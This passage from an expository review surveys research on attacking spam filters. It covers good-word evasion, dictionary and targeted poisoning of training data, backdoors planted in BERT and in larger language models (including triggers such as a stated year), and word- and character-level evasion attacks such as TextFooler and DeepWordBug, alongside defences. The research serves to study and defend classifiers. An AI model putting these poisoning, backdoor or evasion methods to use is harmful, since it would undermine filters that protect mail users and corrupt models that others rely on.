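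Before retraining, the attack with the best words cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maximum entropy. After retraining, naive Bayes blocked slightly more attacked spam than it had blocked without any attack, and maximum entropy blocked only 0.15% less. As in the repeated game of the previous section, the overused words had lost their value to the spammer. (A spammer can also spoil good words on purpose to cause false positives, which is a form of poisoning.)

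This test favoured the filters because the spam in the second set contained words from the same lists as the spam used for retraining, and because Lowd and Meek chose the extra weight that gave the best results on test data. A real spammer would look for new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. The simpler attack on naive Bayes takes 3,083 queries, or about 51 minutes at one query a second, so a filter that retrains once a day could be exposed for hours.

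### Stopping good words from cancelling bad ones

A different defence is to stop adding up the whole message. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, divided each message into parts and trained a classifier to treat it as spam if at least one part looked like spam. The probability that the message is ham is then the product of the probabilities for its parts:

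P(message is ham) = P(part 1 is ham) × P(part 2 is ham) × …

If the part of a message containing "loan" and "offer" has a 1% chance of being ham, the whole message has at most a 1% chance of being ham, even if another part is full of words like "meeting".

How well a filter resists added good words depends on how it divides the message. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four methods of division on 36,674 messages from a public collection, training on one period and testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam and set each classifier so that 90% of the messages it flagged were spam. The best method sorted words into spammy, neutral and legitimate groups, and its detection rate fell only from 96.3% to 92.7%. When the filter instead cut each message in half, the rate fell from 97.2% to 67.3%. Among the ordinary classifiers, logistic regression (the same kind of model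 as Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter) fell from 98.6% to 56.7%, and naive Bayes from 98.4% to 50.0%. Since half of the spam was unaltered, a detection rate of 50% suggests that naive Bayes missed nearly all of the altered half.

A spammer who knows about the defence can evade it more often. The method that cuts messages in half detected 67.3% of spam when the good words were at the end of the message, but only 50.6% when they were scattered throughout. Jorgensen and colleagues also simulated a spammer who knew the training data and added every good word the classifier used to every spam message. The method that sorts words into groups caught 74.3% of this spam, compared with 5.7% for logistic regression, but about 23% of the messages it flagged were legitimate. They considered all the classifiers defeated by this attack.

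Jorgensen and colleagues also tried ignoring good words altogether. The good-word attack no longer had any effect, but the classifier caught at most 75.7% of spam, because good words help a filter recognise legitimate mail. The experiment did not include misspelled words, and splitting the message doesn't help if the filter fails to recognise a misspelled "loan".

Jorgensen and colleagues also tested retraining. After they added 10 good words to half of the training spam, logistic regression's detection rate under the 500-word attack rose by about a third. When they added 30 or more to the training spam, good words began to make a message more likely to be caught. But these words came from the same list of 1,000 as the words in the test messages, and the researchers stressed that retraining helps only if the spammer keeps using the same words. Their own method doesn't depend on having seen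 the attack before.

### Choosing words with the attacker in mind

Many filters use only some of the words in messages, to save time and memory. Developers usually select words for accuracy on ordinary mail, which can make evasion easier. For example, if "loan" identifies most loan spam, "repay" and "lender" add little accuracy and may be left out. The spammer then has to disguise one word instead of three.

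Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, proposed choosing the set of words θ that maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ)

where G is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered mail, S is the average minimum number of words a spammer must change to evade it, and λ sets the importance of S. Their program starts with no words and adds one at a time. Before each addition, it trains a classifier with each candidate word and simulates attacks on it. This takes much more computation than ordinary selection, but the developer can do it before putting the filter into service.

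Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a public email collection from 2007, with a vocabulary of 500 words and 2,500 training messages in each of five runs. The simulated spammer could add good words or disguise bad ones. At a 1% false positive rate, the new method was not significantly worse than ordinary selection on unaltered mail and was significantly better under attack, though the size of the improvement is shown only in graphs. A spammer who changed up to 20 words could still evade the classifier almost every time. Spammers who didn't know the classifier's weights could plan their changes using a substitute trained on 500 messages, provided they knew which words the target used.

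Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea that a classifier is harder to evade if its weight is spread evenly over many words. Across 200 linear classifiers, they found almost no correlation between evenness and the number of changes a spammer needed. A developer therefore can't judge a filter's resistance from the spread of its weights alone and has to simulate attacks. The lack of correlation is compatible with Lowd and Meek's finding that their maximum entropy filter became harder to evade when they reduced its weights.

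### How far the results apply to present filters

Any classifier that still adds up fixed word weights has the weakness that Lowd and Meek measured. SpamAssassin's Bayesian component is one example, though it contributes only part of a message's total spam score. None of these experiments measured how often a manipulated message would get past a complete modern filter.

The numbers of words are harder to apply to a provider's filter. Lowd and Meek had a large training set, but their mail is from 2004 and some of their good words came from 1987 news stories. The other experiments trained their classifiers on between 2,500 and 6,000 messages at a time, and two of them used only 500 features. In Jorgensen and colleagues' main test, only about 10% of the added good words were among those features, so only about 50 of every 500 added words could affect the classifier's score. A provider's classifier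 with a larger vocabulary might use far more of them, and one trained on recent mail would give them different weights. A list of words that works against naive Bayes may also fail against a neural classifier.

The experiments also didn't test whether recipients would still respond to a loan offer followed by 256 unrelated words. Spammers can avoid this problem by hiding the added words, as they still do.

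## Experiments on corrupting a filter's training data

Frequent retraining was the best defence against good words, but a filter that learns from incoming mail also learns from the mail its attackers send. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes how easily this happens. If an organisation retrains its filter on all the mail it receives, everything the attacker sends goes into the training set. If staff label messages by hand, the attacker's messages still go in, correctly labelled as spam. Even a filter that retrains only on its own mistakes will learn from a message written to be misclassified.

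The labels on the planted training messages largely determine what an attacker can achieve. Messages labelled as spam can teach the filter to block legitimate mail. An attacker may want to block one particular message, or cause so many false positives that users switch the filter off and see all the spam. Getting spam past a working filter usually requires messages labelled as ham, which are harder to plant. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which cause errors everywhere, from targeted attacks and from backdoors, which cause errors only when a chosen pattern is present.

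### Making ordinary words look like spam

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, the filter that Wittel and Wu had evaded with common words. They assumed that the attacker could write anything in the body of a message but had little control over its headers, and that every attack message entered the training set labeled as spam. In their dictionary attack, each message contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. Training on these messages raises the spam scores that SpamBayes assigns to those words.

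SpamBayes gives each word a score of

P(w) = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of ham messages that contain it. (It also moves the scores of rare words slightly towards a neutral value.) It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, a message is ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

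Suppose SpamBayes has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and "meeting" appears in 50 of the spam messages and 300 of the ham. Its score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.06), or 0.14. After the filter learns from 101 dictionary messages labelled as spam, the word appears in 151 of 5,101 spam messages and its score is 0.33, which still favours ham. But a rarer word such as "quorum", found in 5 spam and 30 ham messages, rises from 0.14 to 0.78 and becomes evidence of spam. The attack therefore most distorts the scores of uncommon words, including much of the job jargon that Graham expected to identify each person's legitimate mail.

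The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 messages based on mail from the energy company Enron. One version of the attack used a spelling dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings. Nelson and colleagues added 101 attack messages made from the Usenet list to 10,000 training messages. With 1% of its training mail controlled by the attacker, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of ham. The spelling dictionary did less damage. A simulated attack containing every possible word quickly made the filter label all ham as spam.

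The attack was larger than the figure of 1% suggests. When the attacker controlled 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined. A simple limit on message length would stop attacks in this form, though an attacker could spread the words over more messages.

A given number of attack messages does less damage when the training set is larger. With 100 times as much mail in the same proportions, 101 dictionary messages would raise the score of "quorum" only from 0.14 to 0.17. An attacker would need about 10,100 messages to do the same damage, so the attack is a greater threat to a small organisation that trains its own filter than to a large provider.

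### Blocking one expected message

The focused attack is for someone who knows roughly what a particular legitimate message will say. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees. If the customer's filter is trained on this spam, it may block the rival's bid.

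One experiment used 20 legitimate messages as targets and trained SpamBayes on 5,000 other messages. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently. The best-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. When the attacker sent only 100 messages but guessed half the words, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

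A partial guess is enough because the scores of the guessed words rise sharply, while the scores of the other words fall only slightly. The attack messages can also be a normal length. But 300 messages are equal to 6% of the original training mail (the paper gives 16%, apparently by mistake), a much larger share than the dictionary attack needed. The attacker must send them before the filter's next retraining and before the target message arrives.

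### Rejecting harmful messages and moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues first tried a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests each message before the filter learns from it. RONI trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, and compares their errors on 50 further messages. It repeats this with five random samples and rejects the new message if adding it increases the errors too much on average.

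RONI rejected every dictionary message in the experiment and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in each test. Ordinary spam reduced it by up to 4.4, so the gap was not very wide. With only 120 ordinary messages tested, RONI's true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.5%, but each false alarm removes only one training example. An attacker might do better by dividing the dictionary among many messages that each do less harm.

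RONI failed to distinguish the focused attack's messages from ordinary spam. The attack causes the filter to misclassify a message that hasn't arrived yet, and the mail used for testing may contain nothing like that message.

The second defence adjusted the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam, so spam may still score higher than ham. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the training mail and used its scores on the other half to set new thresholds. SpamBayes then never classified ham as spam, and it labelled only a moderate amount of ham "unsure". However, it also labelled nearly all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled just 1% of the training mail.

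In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, SpamAssassin's creator, Mason (2008), said he thought RONI might be worth implementing. However, he had not seen spammers use similar attacks described in a 2004 report. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he already did something like RONI by intuition when he trained a filter by hand.

### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a classifier give the attacker's chosen verdict whenever a message contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) illustrates this with a spam filter. The attacker takes typical spam, adds an invisible pixel or a special character as the trigger, and gets it into the training set labelled as ham. The filter learns to associate the trigger with ham but still works normally on everyone else's mail, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem.

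Even a filter that counts words can learn a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is an invented word that appears in 250 training messages, all labelled ham, and in no other mail. If the filter has equal amounts of spam and ham and adds one to every count to avoid probabilities of zero, the word contributes ln (1/251), or −5.53, to a message's score. Adding it to the loan message lowers the score from 4.61 to −0.92, so the message passes. More training mail wouldn't help if none of it contained the trigger. The dictionary attack, by contrast, has to outweigh what the filter has already learned about ordinary words.

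In a word-counting filter, enough spam words can still outweigh the trigger, but a neural classifier can learn to classify a message by the trigger alone. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) used a quotation at the end of an email as the trigger, since many people sign their messages with one. Nearly 100% of spam with the quotation passed, while the classifier still performed satisfactorily on ordinary spam and ham.

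A person checking the training data may notice wrongly labelled examples, so some attackers use a "clean-label" backdoor, in which the poisoned examples have the correct labels. According to *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), these examples should resemble the rest of the training data closely enough to escape human inspection. A spammer could send harmless messages containing the backdoor's trigger and hope that the filter trains on them as ham.

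The attack probably takes more work if the altered examples must keep their correct labels. In tests on film reviews, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) created backdoors by adding a neutral phrase to between 0.5% and 1% of negative reviews and labelling them positive. For the clean-label version, the researchers added the phrase to 5% or 7% of positive reviews. They chose these rates for their experiment, so the figures aren't the minimum an attacker needs.

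### Backdoors in downloaded models

Developers often start with a model that somebody else has trained, so an attacker may not need access to their mail. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, planted backdoors in BERT, a Transformer that Google had released for general use. They then fine-tuned it as an unsuspecting developer would, to judge film reviews or to detect abusive language or spam.

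Their triggers were five rare letter combinations, such as "cf" and "bb". These strings hardly appear in the developer's data, so fine-tuning has little effect on the numbers that represent them. A common word would set off the backdoor in ordinary messages, and fine-tuning would soon change what the model had learned about it.

The simplest method, BadNet, trains the model on examples with triggers and the attacker's chosen labels. Later fine-tuning can erase this training. Kurita and colleagues therefore developed a method called RIPPLe, which minimises

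L_P + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

L_P is the model's error on examples with triggers, measured against the attacker's chosen labels, and L_FT is its error on the developer's task. ∇ denotes a gradient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the product of the two gradients is negative, a step that improves the model at the developer's task weakens the backdoor. The penalty steers the attacker towards weights where the two kinds of training conflict less.

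RIPPLES, the extended version, first replaces the numbers representing each trigger with the average of those for ten words typical of the class the attacker wants. In a spam filter, the model therefore starts by treating the trigger much like a collection of good words.

The table gives the results for spam. Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on Enron mail. In some tests the attacker had the same data, and in others only the Ling-Spam collection. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines how much of a class the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that class. The scores here are averaged over spam and ham.

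| Attacker's data | Method | Spam with triggers accepted as ham | F1 on unaltered mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 0.4% | 99.0 |
| Enron | BadNet | 97.1% | 41.0 |
| Enron | RIPPLe | 0.4% | 98.8 |
| Enron | RIPPLES | 57.8% | 98.8 |
| Ling-Spam | BadNet | 97.3% | 41.0 |
| Ling-Spam | RIPPLe | 24.5% | 68.1 |
| Ling-Spam | RIPPLES | 60.5% | 68.8 |

BadNet's high success rates mean little, because its classifier was almost useless. Its F1 was 41, which a program that called every message ham would also get on mail that was 70% ham. A developer would probably notice that, and would probably also notice the F1 of 68.8 from the RIPPLES model trained with Ling-Spam. The only convincing backdoor was made by RIPPLES with full knowledge of the developer's data. It got 57.8% of the spam through with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas the same method succeeded 100% of the time on film reviews.

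Kurita and colleagues suspected that spam was harder to attack because it contains strong signals, including repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes. They also had to insert 30 triggers in each example, which averaged 328 words, or about one for every 11 words. Some examples were chains of several emails, so a single email would contain fewer triggers. Even so, a reader would probably notice the stray letters unless the spammer hid them. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) also found that backdoors worked less well on long texts, including Enron mail, and that a trigger every ten words made them work nearly as well as they did on short film reviews.

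The backdoor's survival depended on how the developer fine-tuned the model. On film reviews, raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut RIPPLES's success rate from 100% to 65%, and using smaller training batches as well cut it to 63.1%. The higher learning rate also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by about two percentage points. For spam, training failed at higher learning rates, so the experiment can't show whether raising the rate would remove that backdoor. The 2021 study found that ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes the top layers of the network, so its attack planted the backdoor in lower layers.

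Developers can check that a download matches the publisher's original, but this doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. Kurita and colleagues also searched for triggers by adding each word in the vocabulary to sample texts and counting how many labels changed. Rare words that changed many labels stood out in the film review and abuse classifiers but were less obvious in the spam classifier, where the backdoor was weaker.

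This kind of search can miss triggers that aren't single words. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, includes backdoors triggered by a statement that the year is 2027 or by a request written in youth slang.

### How many documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's size affects how hard it is to poison. Researchers had usually described poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more data. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

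The attack worked on every size of model tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The number needed did not rise with model size, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of its training text. After the trigger, perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, increased by more than 200. An increase of 50 was already noticeable.

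Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to how an email provider would adapt a language model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on it. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

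A provider therefore can't assume that a huge training set dilutes a backdoor the way it dilutes a dictionary attack. But the figure of 250 documents hasn't been established for spam filters. None of these models sorted mail, and Souly and colleagues left open whether other behaviours need more documents. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the safety training that normally follows.

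### Who controls the labels

An attacker can get spam labelled as ham at a large provider by using the "not spam" button, which is meant for rescuing legitimate mail from the spam folder. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, reported that spammers were using bots to control large numbers of compromised webmail accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes let the spammers keep sending from the same IP addresses for longer. Because the accounts belonged to real people, a provider couldn't stop the attack just by ignoring votes from newly created accounts.

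Google has confirmed that spammers tried to corrupt the training data of Gmail's filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He didn't say how many accounts took part or how much extra spam got through, so it's unclear from his account whether the attacks worked.

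Bursztein recommended limiting how much each user or internet address can contribute to the training data, or giving less weight to each additional report. Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, similarly advises that a small group of sources shouldn't supply most of the training sample. That limit is far too loose for SpamBayes, where corrupting 1% of the training data was enough to do serious damage. A limit on each account is stricter, but if 250 examples were enough for a backdoor and each account could contribute one, the attacker would need only 250 accounts. Bursztein described an active black market in accounts.

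He also advised comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and testing it on a fixed set of curated examples before release. These tests should catch a dictionary attack, which makes the filter misclassify ordinary mail. They are much less likely to catch a backdoor or a focused attack, because the test messages may not include the trigger or the target. RONI missed focused attacks for the same reason.

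Attackers can also report legitimate mail as spam. Bursztein expected people to use any feedback system against legitimate users, and advised providers not to penalise a sender because of reports alone. Yahoo's complaint limit is 0.3%, so 31 complaints would put a newsletter that reaches 10,000 Yahoo inboxes over the limit. A rival could sign up 31 accounts and report every issue. Whether this would work depends on how well Yahoo recognises false complaints.

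Taking labels from other security software instead of users may not prevent poisoning. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) poisoned malware detectors that learned from the verdicts of antivirus programs, including Microsoft Defender. The researchers tested several defences, some of which removed the 5% of samples in each class that looked most suspicious. A few defences made the attack less successful in particular cases, but for most combinations of detector and defence, its success rate stayed close to what it was with no defence. A spam filter that trains on another filter's verdicts could have the same weakness, because anyone who can fool the first filter can influence what the second one learns.

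## Experiments on misleading neural classifiers by changing words and letters

A list of good words is less reliable against a neural classifier because a word's effect depends on its context, so the attacker usually has to find out which words matter in each message. In the usual attack, the attacker ranks the message's words by their effect on the classifier's score and tries replacements for the highest-ranked word. The attacker discards replacements that spoil the text, keeps the most effective of the rest, and moves on to the next word until the classification changes.

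### Ranking and replacing words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built a version of this attack called TextFooler. It is a black-box attack, but it needs the classifier's score as well as its verdict. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and calculates the word's importance as

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

where X is the message and F is the score that the classifier gives to the correct class. If deleting the word is enough to change the verdict, TextFooler also adds the rise in the score of the new class. In a filter with only two classes, this doubles the word's importance. TextFooler then removes words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them would damage the grammar.

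For the most important word, TextFooler looks up the 50 closest words in a collection of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) designed for finding synonyms. It keeps those that are similar enough and have the same part of speech, substitutes each into the message, and uses a separate language model to check that the whole text still resembles the original. If any remaining candidate changes the verdict, TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the text closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

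Suppose a neural classifier gives the loan message a 99% probability of being spam, and this drops to 80% without "loan" and to 95% without "offer". TextFooler starts with "loan" because removing it lowers the probability more. If replacing "loan" with "credit" lowers the probability to 85% and replacing it with "advance" lowers it to 70%, TextFooler uses "advance" and then looks for a synonym for "offer".

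Jin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on five kinds of text, none of them email, then used TextFooler against it on 1,000 texts of each kind.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News items, by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
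| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

At these rates, an email of 200 words would take about 1,000 queries. Lowd and Meek's simpler attack on naive Bayes took 3,083 queries, but it produced a list that worked for any message. A reusable list matters less to a spammer who sends a million copies of one text and needs to disguise it only once, at least until the filter learns to recognise the copies. But large providers don't reveal their scores, so the spammer would have to run TextFooler against a substitute classifier.

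### Using gradients instead of queries

An attacker who has the model's internals can skip most of the trial and error, as Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, showed with an attack that changes letters. In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols, there are 200 × 69 = 13,800 ways to replace a single character, and a black-box attacker would need a query to test each one. HotFlip runs the classifier once on the text and calculates the gradient once, then estimates the effect of every replacement from that. If J is the classifier's error, replacing character a with character b changes J by approximately

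∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

where x(a) and x(b) are the inputs that record whether a or b occupies that position. The estimate can be wrong, because replacing a letter is not a small change. HotFlip therefore keeps the ten most promising combinations of changes at each step instead of committing itself to one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a neural network that read news items character by character and sorted them by topic. The attack could change up to 10% of an item's characters. It misled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when the researchers counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. When they lowered that threshold to 50%, HotFlip changed an average of 4.2% of the characters.

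A character-based classifier can represent any string of letters, including words it has never seen. But a misspelled word may have nearly the same representation as a different word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the word with the closest representation was "moral".

### Misspellings and the unknown token

A word-based classifier has a fixed vocabulary and represents every word outside it by the same "unknown" token. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) exploits this with an attack called DeepWordBug. The attack ranks words by importance, then misspells the highest-ranked ones by swapping letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. A reader can usually still work out the intended word, but the classifier receives only the "unknown" token.

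DeepWordBug can rank words in several ways. It can replace each word in turn with the unknown token and measure how much the score changes. It can also use what Gao and colleagues called the temporal tail score, which compares the score of the end of the message, starting from a given word, with the score of the same passage without that word. With both methods, the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. DeepWordBug then edits words in ranked order until it reaches a fixed limit on edits and, unlike TextFooler, doesn't check the classifier's prediction after each change.

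Gao and colleagues tested the attack on the Enron spam collection, allowing up to 30 edits per message. Messages averaged 190 words. Their word-based classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order and carries information forward from one to the next. Its accuracy fell from 96.4% to 25.8% when they ranked words by the temporal tail score, an attack success rate of 73.2%. In one example, misspelling two words of an advertisement for refinancing lowered its spam score from 0.9995 to 0.1356. A character-based network did much better, with accuracy falling from 95.6% to 75.4% under the most effective of DeepWordBug's rankings and to 69.0% when the attacker used gradients.

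These results overstate the benefit to spammers, because accuracy also falls when the classifier marks ham as spam. In the Enron collection, 70% of the unknown tokens were in spam, so an unknown token was evidence of spam. If a naive Bayes filter had learned this from equal amounts of spam and ham text, each unknown token would add ln (70/30), or 0.85, to a message's score. Misspelling "loan" would then lower the score by 3.00 − 0.85 = 2.15, while misspelling "meeting" in a legitimate message would raise its score by 1.79 + 0.85 = 2.64. Gao and colleagues concluded that their attack was better at making ham look like spam than at making spam look like ham. Even misspelling words at random reduced the LSTM's accuracy on Enron mail to 67.8%, a relative fall of 30%, compared with no more than 11% on their seven other collections.

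A spelling corrector fixes some of the misspellings before the text reaches the classifier. Gao and colleagues tested one on news items, where DeepWordBug had reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 88.5% to about 12–15%. The corrector raised accuracy to 77.3% when the attack had swapped two letters in each chosen word, but only to 33.7% when it had deleted two. Correction also adds processing time to every message, and a spammer can test altered messages on the same corrector.

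### Leaving the links intact

These attacks can all change parts of an email that must stay as they are. Changing one letter of a web address, for example, can make a link useless. *ReinforceBug*, by Sabir, Babar and Gaire, describes an attack that leaves links, email addresses and names unchanged. The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that bring a reward. The actions are 14 kinds of change, such as misspelling a word, replacing it with a synonym or adding a related word next to it. The reward is higher when the change fools the classifier with few altered words and few language errors.

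ReinforceBug learns which changes work across a whole collection of messages, and can then use them on new ones. The table compares it with TextFooler and with TextBugger, an earlier attack that combines misspellings and synonyms. The comparison uses the Enron messages that ReinforceBug learned from, and the target was a neural network with an accuracy of 98.3%.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Links changed | Similarity to original |
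|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 43.1% | 46.6% | 35.2% | 61.5% |
| TextFooler | 22.3% | 10.6% | 9.1% | 76.6% |
| ReinforceBug | 33.2% | 11.1% | 0% | 85.7% |

The success rates barely changed on new messages: 42.4% for TextBugger, 21.0% for TextFooler and 31.8% for ReinforceBug. TextBugger's lead is of little use to a spammer, since it altered nearly half the words and about a third of the links. These rates also include ham that the classifier marked as spam.

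TextFooler's 21% success rate on email in Sabir and colleagues' experiments is far below its results on reviews and news in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but much of the gap must come from differences in how the two teams set up the attack and the classifiers, rather than from email being harder to disguise. When Sabir and colleagues ran TextFooler on business reviews from Yelp, it succeeded 39.3% of the time. In Jin and colleagues' test on the same kind of reviews, it reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 96.0% to 2.1%, a success rate of 97.8%.

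Sabir and colleagues also tested whether the altered emails fooled classifiers they had not been written for. ReinforceBug's emails fooled a character-based network 47.3% of the time and two word-based networks 27.5% and 16.3% of the time. A spammer who tested emails on a substitute classifier would therefore need, on average, about two to six altered emails for each one that fooled the real classifier. The researchers left out BERT because it had performed poorly on their collections, which contain many misspellings.

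### Six classifiers under the same attacks

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) tested a wider range of neural classifiers on email. They used an LSTM, an LSTM with attention (which learns how much weight to give each word), a convolutional network (which looks for short patterns of words), a simple dense network, a small Transformer trained from scratch, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that they fine-tuned. They trained and tested each on three public collections: 9,354 messages from SpamAssassin, 33,716 from Enron and 75,419 from the 2007 TREC spam-filtering competition.

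They compared three methods of choosing which words to attack:

- **Replace-one score:** DeepWordBug's method of swapping each word for the unknown token.
- **Spam weights:** the LSTM's score for each word on its own, as if it were a one-word message. This takes one query per word, and the attacker can reuse the resulting list on any message.
- **Attention weights:** the weights that the attention layer gives to the words. The attacker needs a model's internals for this, though it can be the attacker's own model.

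Hotoğlu and colleagues calculated the spam weights with their LSTM, so using these weights against the other five classifiers is a transfer attack. On Enron mail, they selected 3% of the words in the collection. They then deleted these words, replaced them with the unknown token, synonyms or antonyms, or altered 30% of their letters.

The headings in Hotoğlu and colleagues' results tables appear to be wrong. True positives (TP) and false negatives (FN) should add up to the number of spam messages, which no attack can change. In the Enron tables, TP and FP always add up to 3,247 instead, and TN and FN to 3,497. The FP column must therefore count errors on the same class of mail as TP. If that class is spam, the FP column shows missed spam and the FN column shows ham marked as spam. This agrees with their explanation that spam passed as ham because it had lost its spam words.

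The table below shows how many of the 3,247 spam messages each classifier caught when the attacker chose words by their spam weight.

| Classifier | No attack | Unknown token | Word deleted | Letters inserted | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3,208 | 241 | 914 | 852 | 3,019 |
| LSTM with attention | 3,213 | 1,655 | 1,935 | 1,894 | 3,089 |
| Convolutional | 3,207 | 2,508 | 1,750 | 1,718 | 3,074 |
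| Dense | 3,210 | 1,976 | 1,872 | 1,858 | 3,048 |
| Transformer | 3,165 | 2,347 | 2,349 | 2,330 | 3,074 |
| DistilBERT | 3,085 | 274 | 2,006 | 868 | 2,907 |

This reading is uncertain because the totals would also be constant if the headings TP and TN were swapped, in which case the 3,247 messages would be ham. Hotoğlu and colleagues report 3,434 spam and 3,309 ham messages in the Enron test set. These figures match neither total, but they are closer to the totals with the headings swapped. If the headings were swapped, the attacks caused false positives, as unknown tokens tended to do in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and a spammer would gain nothing from the attacks.

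On the first reading, DistilBERT's detection rate fell from 95.0% to 8.4% with unknown tokens and to 26.7% with inserted letters. (Another table in the paper says DistilBERT caught 3,195 spam messages before the attack, not 3,085.) The LSTM did about as badly, which is less surprising because the attacker used the LSTM's scores to choose which words to change. Pre-training gave no protection here. The small Transformer trained only on this mail still caught about 72% of spam under both attacks.

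Hotoğlu and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models are sensitive to noise and cope badly with specialised vocabulary. The result with unknown tokens may have a simpler explanation. DistilBERT's tokeniser splits an unfamiliar word into smaller, familiar pieces, so it seldom uses the unknown token, and a text full of unknown tokens is unlike anything the model has learned from. The tokeniser would split misspelled words too, so a spammer couldn't reproduce this attack just by misspelling words. The result for inserted letters is a better guide to what spammers could do to DistilBERT.

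The attacker's method of choosing words greatly affected the results. With unknown tokens, DistilBERT caught 274 spam messages when the attacker used spam weights, 2,705 with attention weights and 2,964 with replace-one scores. Spam weights also took less than a minute to calculate, while replace-one scores took hours. With replace-one scores, unknown tokens caused some classifiers to make more errors on legitimate messages than on spam. The dense network, for example, missed only 11 spam messages but marked 1,683 of the 3,497 legitimate ones as spam.

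Replacing words with synonyms had little effect on any classifier, and DistilBERT still caught 89.5% of the spam. This is consistent with TextFooler's success against BERT, because TextFooler searches more thoroughly. It tries up to 50 synonyms for each word, checks how they affect the classifier's output and continues until the classification changes. Hotoğlu and colleagues selected the words in advance and didn't search for the most damaging synonyms. Many of the selected words had no synonym and stayed unchanged. Their result shows that DistilBERT can withstand careless rewording, but a spammer with access to its scores could get much more spam past it.

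Results on the other two collections were broadly similar. The Transformer and DistilBERT were more robust on SpamAssassin's mail than on Enron's, which Hotoğlu and colleagues attribute to SpamAssassin's shorter messages. The attacks had less effect on the TREC collection, but they selected only 0.3% of the words there. DistilBERT, from 2019, is the newest model in any of these email experiments, so the results are weak evidence about the language models that providers have introduced since.

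### Mail unlike the training data

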